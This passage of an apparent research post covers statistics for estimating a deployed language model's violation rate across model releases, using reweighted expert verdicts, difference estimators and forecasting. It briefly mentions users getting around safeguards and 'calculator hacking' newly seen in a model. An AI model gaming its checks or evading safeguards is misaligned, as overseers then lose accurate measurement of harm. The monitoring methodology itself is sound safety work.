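The simplest remedy is to cut the data at known release dates and let the procedure choose a window only within one model's time in service. Adaptive windows are meant for changes at unknown dates, but a developer knows when they replaced the model. The cut can lose some precision if the release changed nothing. Had the new model been running in both months, the balance heuristic would have lowered the standard error from 99.5 to about 70. Giving up that reduction seems reasonable to avoid an error of several hundred violations. A plain average of the two months would have raised the standard error to about 144, because the old detector leaves 740 of the new model's violations to the random sample. Cutting at release dates does not address undated changes, such as users discovering a new way around the model's safeguards.

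Reviewing more unflagged outputs also works, since it lowers the largest weight. The developer would have to raise the random rate from 1% to about 8% before the procedure kept the months separate in a typical sample. Experts would then read about 79,000 unflagged outputs a month instead of 9,900.

A better method can narrow the intervals without extra reviews. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that simple bounds for weighted data grow in proportion to the largest possible weight, while intervals based on betting adapt to the variation in the data. To build a betting interval, the analyst imagines betting against each candidate value of the mean and excludes the values against which the bets would have won too much. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) gives a version whose width approaches that of the normal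 approximation in large samples, though a sample expected to contain one violation is too small for that result to apply. The paper also extends the method to sampling without replacement.

For yes-or-no verdicts there is also an exact method, which Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas use as a benchmark. It calculates which numbers of unflagged violations could plausibly have produced the number found in the random sample. One violation in month two's sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 900 to 1,455 for the month's total. Ten in month one's sample give roughly 1,480 to 2,830. The intervals do not quite overlap, so someone comparing them directly would not pool the two months.

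The adaptive procedure would still pool the two months if it used the same exact limits. It compares month two with the average of both months, which is only 500 away, instead of with month one, which is 1,000 away. The largest plausible errors would be about 455 for month two alone and 434 for both months, so the procedure would again detect no bias and would pool because the pooled error is slightly smaller. A developer who suspects a change at a particular date should directly compare the periods before and after that date.

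*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) replaces the theoretical bound with a bootstrap. The method repeatedly redraws the recent data with replacement, records how much the estimate changes, and rejects a longer window if it fits the recent data worse than 90% of the redrawn estimates do. If month two's random sample contains one violation, the limit is a difference of 100, so the rule rejects the pooled estimate of 1,500. Across all possible random samples, the rule would drop month one about 96% of the time.

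The rule is too strict when only the detector has changed. If the new model had been running in both months, the bootstrap would still drop month one more than half the time, because the limit is based only on month two's small sampling error and leaves out month one's much larger one. The rule's justification also assumes large samples. When month two's random sample contains no violations, redrawing it never changes the estimate of unflagged violations, so the limit is zero and the rule rejects any older data that give a different estimate. For a developer who has just retrained the model, being too strict is the safer mistake, since dropping good data makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it towards the old model.

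## Using earlier labels to estimate the current rate

Using only data collected since the latest model release keeps the old model's behaviour out of the current estimate, but it leaves thousands of expert verdicts unused. Most of those verdicts are still correct, because retraining changes how often a model produces a given output but doesn't change whether that output is a violation. A developer can therefore reuse them even if the outputs have changed. For example, it can reweight the old outputs to match the new model's, or train a predictor on the old verdicts and correct its predictions with current reviews.

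### Reweighting old outputs to the new model

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a stored output gives the chance that the model would write the whole of it in reply to a given prompt. A developer who has kept both models can compute this chance for each of them. The ratio of the two, called the *likelihood ratio*, shows how much more or less often the new model would write that output. Each output o that experts reviewed in month one, written in reply to prompt x, then gets the weight

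weight of o = [M_new(o | x) / M_old(o | x)] / s_1(o)

On average, M_old and s_1 cancel, leaving the number of violations the new model would make in reply to month one's prompts. Regenerating the answers with the new model would measure the same quantity, but experts would have to judge them. Reweighting takes one pass of each stored output through the new model and no further expert time.

In the running example, the new model makes a fifth as many X violations as the old one and four fifths as many Y violations. If the likelihood ratio is 0.2 for every X violation and 0.8 for every Y violation, the estimate averages 1,000 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.8 = 1,000, which is correct.

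#### Conditions

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) states two conditions for using such weights in reinforcement learning. The old model must be able to produce whatever the new model produces, and the score of an output must not depend on the model's parameters. For reviewed outputs, the second condition means that experts judge only the transcript, regardless of which model wrote it.

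The transcript must also contain everything the model wrote, including hidden reasoning, because the probability of a final answer alone is a sum over every chain of thought that could have led to it, which nobody can compute. For an agent, the ratio covers only the model's own tokens. The probabilities of the tools' responses cancel if the tools would respond to the same call in the same way for both models.

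The weights don't correct for a change in prompts. To estimate the current rate, the developer would also have to multiply each weight by Q_new(x) / Q_old(x), the factor by which the frequency of prompt x has changed. Long prompts rarely repeat word for word, so the developer would have to estimate this ratio for groups of similar prompts. The estimate could then be wrong if the mix of prompts within a group has also changed.

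Reweighting old labels misses new kinds of failure. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) explains that logs contain no information about actions that the old decision rule never took, so a weighted estimate leaves them out. Adding a predictor helps only to the extent that it is right about cases it has never seen. Suppose that 300 of the new model's 800 Y violations are of a kind that the old model never produced. The reweighted estimate would average 700 instead of 1,000. The likelihood ratios should average 1 over all the old outputs, so a lower average would in principle be a warning sign, but 300 missing outputs in a million would lower it only to 0.9997.

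A language model assigns almost any text some tiny probability, so the condition rarely fails outright. But if the old model would have produced a particular failure once in a billion outputs, a log of a million outputs will almost certainly not contain it. Calculator hacking, which OpenAI first saw in GPT-5.1, is very unlikely to have appeared in reweighted outputs from GPT-5.

The developer also needs accurate probabilities. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes how two programs running the same model give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they differ in numerical precision and in how they batch the work. One remedy is to record each token's probability when the model writes it and use the recorded values as the old model's probabilities.

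#### The cost in precision

The weight of a long output is a product of hundreds of ratios, so small differences between the models add up. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the damage by the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

This equals the number of outputs if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if a single output has nearly all the weight.

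Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 0.01, so the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. For outputs of T tokens, the effective sample size is then e^(−0.01 × T) times the actual size. The table shows this factor and the standard error in the running example, where the ratios average 0.2 for X violations and 0.8 for Y violations. The standard errors include chance variation in the models' outputs. Calculated the same way, the standard error of month two's own estimate is 104.

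| Length of output | Effective share of the sample | Share of outputs with half the total weight | Standard error, month one reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 16% | 400 |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2,900 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005% | 0.08% | 36,000 |

At 500 tokens, the standard error is almost three times the number the developer wants to estimate. The estimate is also usually too low, because most samples contain none of the rare violations with very large weights.

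Shortcuts that limit extreme weights introduce bias. Capping the weights removes part of the total. Replacing the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean makes the weights depend on length in the wrong way, according to *VESPO* (2026). For example, if every token is 1% more likely under the new model, the correct weight is 2.7 for 100 tokens and 145 for 500, but the geometric mean is 1.01 for both.

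#### Tests on real models

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a chatbot comparison site. They logged the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and reweighted them to estimate the average quality of four alternatives: an identical copy, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a deliberately unhelpful one. The effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the logged sample for the three that differed from the original. It was 26% for the identical copy, when it should have been close to 100%, so inaccurate probabilities were part of the problem. A developer could avoid some of this inaccuracy by recording the probabilities as the model generates each answer.

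Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample above 80%. The estimates still put pairs of models in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as chance. When the weights are nearly equal, the estimate for every model is close to the old model's own average, which makes the models hard to rank.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to the old model rarely writing the kinds of answers that are typical of the new one. Suppose a type of output makes up a share α of the new model's outputs and a share β of the old model's. They prove that, however the weights are adjusted, its contribution to the standard error is at least √(α/β) times what it would be with the same number of fresh outputs. For a style that rose from 0.1% of outputs to 10%, that is at least a factor of ten. They recommend generating new answers for open-ended text, but think reweighting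 may still work for short outputs, near-identical models and choices between tools.

Reweighting could be more practical for monitoring agents when their actions are short. If the developer takes everything before a command as given and reweights only the command, the weight is a product of far fewer token ratios. With the ratios above, 30-token commands would give an effective sample size that is 74% of the actual one.

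Related evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where systems often train a model on text from a slightly older version of itself. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using text from versions up to ten updates behind. The effective sample size collapsed during training, and accuracy then dropped sharply, even though they capped the importance weights. Retraining before a release usually involves far more than ten updates.

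Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, but with simulated robots instead of language models. Proximal policy optimization is a common training algorithm that normally discards its data after each round. Reusing data from the last four rounds consistently improved the final result. With eight rounds the benefit levelled off, and it disappeared for a hopping robot, which scored 2,530 without reuse, 3,220 with four rounds and 2,130 with eight. Old data may not be the only cause of that drop, since the eight-round version also made eight times as many updates. When the number of updates was the same, eight rounds scored 2,750 and four rounds 2,810. Montenegro and colleagues conclude that the versions sharing data should stay similar to one another, but a developer can't arrange that when retraining is meant to change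 the model's behaviour.

#### Combining both months

One of their two weighting schemes applies the balance heuristic to the models' own probabilities, which suggests a better way to use likelihoods. For reviewed outputs from both months, the equivalent weight is

weight of o = M_new(o | x) / [M_old(o | x) × s_1(o) + M_new(o | x) × s_2(o)]

This version accounts for how often each model produces the output, whereas the balance estimate assumed one fixed population. It is unbiased if both models receive the same mix of prompts. The weight cannot exceed 1 / s_2(o), which is at most 100 in the example. If the new model fails in a way the old one never did, month two's reviews can find that failure.

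The standard error in the running example would be about 76 for outputs of 100 tokens, 91 for 500 and 99 for 1,000, compared with 104 for month two alone. Old data can improve the estimate somewhat, but it stops contributing when the models are too different. The developer has to run about 1,900 confirmed violations through both models and both detectors, and errors in the probabilities or a change in prompts would still bias the result. I expect the gain to be small for most retrained models, given the effective sample sizes Landesberg and Narayan found.

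### Correcting a prediction with current reviews

Old verdicts can also serve as training data. The developer trains a predictor on month one's reviewed outputs, and for any output o it gives a probability g(o) that an expert would call it a violation. The developer applies the predictor to all of month two's outputs, adds up the probabilities, and corrects the total with month two's reviews:

estimate = sum of g(o) over all current outputs + sum of [y(o) − g(o)] / s_2(o) over current reviewed outputs

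Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*. It resembles the outcome-model estimator for pooled data, but both sums cover only month two, so the calculation does not use the old model's violation rate.

Suppose the predictor predicts 1,300 violations in month two, 1,100 among flagged outputs and 200 among the rest. Experts read every flagged output and confirm 900 violations, so the correction for flagged outputs is exactly −200. The unflagged outputs contain 100 violations, so the correction estimated from the random sample of them averages −100. With both corrections, the estimate averages 1,300 − 300 = 1,000.

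A bad predictor adds no bias, because the second sum removes, on average, whatever the predictor adds to the first. If it had predicted 5,000 violations, the correction would have averaged −4,000. If it gave every output a probability of zero, the formula would reduce to the ordinary weighted estimate.

This holds under two conditions. Every output with a prediction above zero must have some chance of review, even if it is plainly harmless, or the reviews can't correct the predictor's error on it. The developer must also not train the predictor on the verdicts used to correct it. A predictor that had memorised those verdicts would make no errors on the reviewed outputs, so the correction would be zero. If the developer needs current verdicts for training, it can divide them into groups and predict each group's verdicts with a version of the predictor trained on the other groups.

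#### What a bad predictor costs

The predictor's errors affect precision. In month two, each unflagged output adds 99 × [y(o) − g(o)]² to the variance. Without a predictor, the 100 unflagged violations give a standard error of 99.5.

Now suppose that the 200 violations predicted among unflagged outputs come from 400 outputs with a probability of one half each. Of these, 80 are violations, and the predictor gives zero to everything else, including the other 20 violations. The predictor finds 80% of what the detector missed, but the squared errors add up to 400 × 0.25 + 20 = 120, and the standard error rises to 109. Its probabilities for the 400 outputs are too high, since only a fifth of them are violations.

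A much worse predictor, which also gave 10,000 harmless outputs a probability of one half and found none of the missed violations, would raise the standard error to roughly 500.

Scaling down the predictions can fix overconfidence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version called prediction-powered inference, which multiplies every prediction by a coefficient λ. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and with a suitable λ its variance is no higher than without the predictor. The best λ for the unflagged outputs here is 0.4, which lowers the standard error to 91. Experts would have to read about 1,900 more outputs to get the same precision from a larger random sample.

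But a developer with such a predictor would do better to send all 400 suspicious outputs to the experts. The random sample would then be needed to estimate only 20 violations, and the standard error would fall to about 45. When violations are rare, old verdicts are probably more useful for choosing what to review than for adjusting the estimate afterwards. The developer has to log this new choice because it becomes part of the selection rule.

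Old verdicts also underrepresent the violations that the old detector tended to miss. Month one's reviews contain about 900 X violations but only about 109 Y violations, so they give a predictor less training data on Y, the type that the new model mostly produces.

#### Testing whether a predictor still works

Landesberg and Narayan use a similar correction. Their predictor uses a cheap AI judge's scores to estimate the scores that GPT-5, a more expensive model, would give. When they used the cheap scores uncorrected, their 95% intervals never contained the true average. When they applied the correction and accounted for uncertainty in the predictor, about 95% of the intervals did.

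They also used 50 to 200 fresh labels to test whether the predictor's errors averaged zero for each new model. The predictor passed for the identical copy, the larger model and the changed system prompt. It failed for the unhelpful model, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That test works better for quality scores than for rare violations. At month two's prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 200 outputs would have less than a one-in-five chance of containing a violation, so a predictor that missed every violation would usually pass. Applying the correction every time is safer than dropping it after a successful test.

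### The regression-assisted estimator

Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, let current data adjust the old predictor. They fit a line to the current reviewed cases, with weights for how likely each case was to enter the sample, and replace g(o) with a + b × g(o):

estimate = sum of [a + b × g(o)] over all current outputs + sum of [y(o) − a − b × g(o)] / s_2(o) over current reviewed outputs

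If the old predictor is twice as high as it should be, b will be about one half. If it has become useless, b will be close to zero.

Several familiar estimators are special cases. Setting a and b to 0 gives inverse-probability weighting, and setting a to 0 and b to 1 gives the difference estimator. Fitting a and leaving out the predictor gives a ratio of two weighted totals, the same form as Pinterest's estimate.

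The estimate is slightly biased because a and b come from the same sample as the correction. Liu and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, while the standard error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. In a large sample the bias is therefore negligible, and the usual 95% interval is valid.

#### Experiments with film ratings and videos

Liu and colleagues tested the estimators on two recommendation problems in which preferences change over time. One used real film ratings from MovieLens, divided into 24 intervals of 60 days, with 1,923 active users and 19 genres. The other was a semi-synthetic problem that took 31,703 cases and 47 possible actions from a YouTube dataset and made the rewards rise and fall in waves, with some noise. In each interval, the estimators used a new sample and the data from earlier intervals to estimate how well a fixed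 recommendation rule would do.

The study compared sliding windows, which treat data from recent intervals as if it were current, with the difference and regression-assisted estimators, which use old data only to build a predictor. The windows' accuracy depended heavily on how many past intervals they included. The two estimators were much less sensitive to that choice, and the regression-assisted estimator had the lower error, especially with small samples and short windows.

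The results for 95% intervals are more relevant to a developer who has to report uncertainty. Sliding windows that included past data had poor coverage: their intervals contained the true value too rarely. On MovieLens, including even one past time period caused this problem. The difference estimator, the regression-assisted estimator and estimates from current data alone all kept the intended coverage, and the regression-assisted intervals were the narrowest.

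This is good evidence that a predictor is a safer way to reuse old data than a window, but it is less clear how much precision a developer would gain. In these experiments the users and genres stayed the same while the ratings changed, whereas in monitoring the outputs change while the verdict on a given output stays the same. The difference estimator is valid in both cases because it relies on current outputs and current verdicts. Liu and colleagues also found that they could add up the predictions over an earlier period's users with little loss of accuracy. That shortcut would fail in monitoring, because adding up the predictions over the old model's outputs would bring back the error that the method avoids.

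Ratings are also far more informative than rare violations, since every rating is evidence of a user's taste. Month two's random sample would contain about four of the 400 suspicious outputs and, on average, one violation. That is too few to fit a reliable slope, and the large-sample theory doesn't apply. The developer would do better to set the slope in advance, using verdicts held back from month one, or to wait until it has several months of reviews of the new model.

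A few current labels can still improve the estimate more than many earlier ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models from those of earlier models. Adding a few of a new model's own scores improved the predictions more than adding more old models did. Violation rates differ from benchmark scores, but predicting a new model's rate from its predecessors' rates is much the same problem.

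### Forecasting the next period

Sometimes a developer wants to forecast the rate for a future period, perhaps to decide how many reviewers to hire. The simplest approach is to estimate each past period separately and extend the trend. When Liu and colleagues did this, estimators with little bias generally gave the best forecasts, even when their individual estimates were noisy. Some sliding windows were accurate for the current interval but poor for the next one, probably because fitting a trend averages out random noise but not a consistent bias.

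A trend fitted across a model release can be misleading. In the running example, a straight line through 2,000 violations in month one and 1,000 in month two would forecast zero for month three. But the fall came from retraining, and there is no reason to expect the new model to keep improving after release.

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use patterns that repeat. To forecast a future time, their estimator borrows from past times that share a feature with it, such as the season or the day of the week:

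forecast = average over past records of [match / p × w × (y − f) + f′]

Here match is 1 if the record shares the feature with the future time and 0 otherwise, p is the share of past records with the feature, and w is the usual importance weight. The recorded outcome is y, f is a regression's prediction of y, and f′ is the regression's prediction for the future time. If a seventh of the records are from Mondays, a forecast for next Monday counts each Monday's prediction error seven times and leaves out the errors from other days.

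Shimizu and colleagues prove that the forecast is biased only when the regression does not predict a change between matching times. A finer feature, such as the month instead of the season, reduces this bias but increases the variance because fewer records match.

In a simulation with eight seasons, they used one year's data to forecast the next. Their method followed the seasonal changes and was more accurate than the alternatives, but it had no advantage when the seasons explained little of the variation. They also used it to choose recommendations on KuaiRec, a dataset from a Chinese video app, training on about a month of data and testing on the next. The average outcome was 1.67, compared with 1.48 for the best existing method. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.63 and 0.31, so the difference is less than one standard error if the runs were independent. The simulation is therefore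 the stronger evidence.

The method requires the feature to have occurred before, so that p is above zero. Weekdays meet this condition within a week or two of a release, and a developer could use them to forecast weekly patterns in what users ask. Seasons rarely meet it, because few models stay in service for more than a year. A new model version never meets it, because its share of past records is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

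Defining the feature more broadly, as "the first month after a release", would make p positive but wouldn't help much, because releases don't change behaviour in a consistent direction. The changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, for example, were mixed. The prompts may repeat, however, so a developer preparing for the start of a school year could replay the previous September's prompts through the new model.
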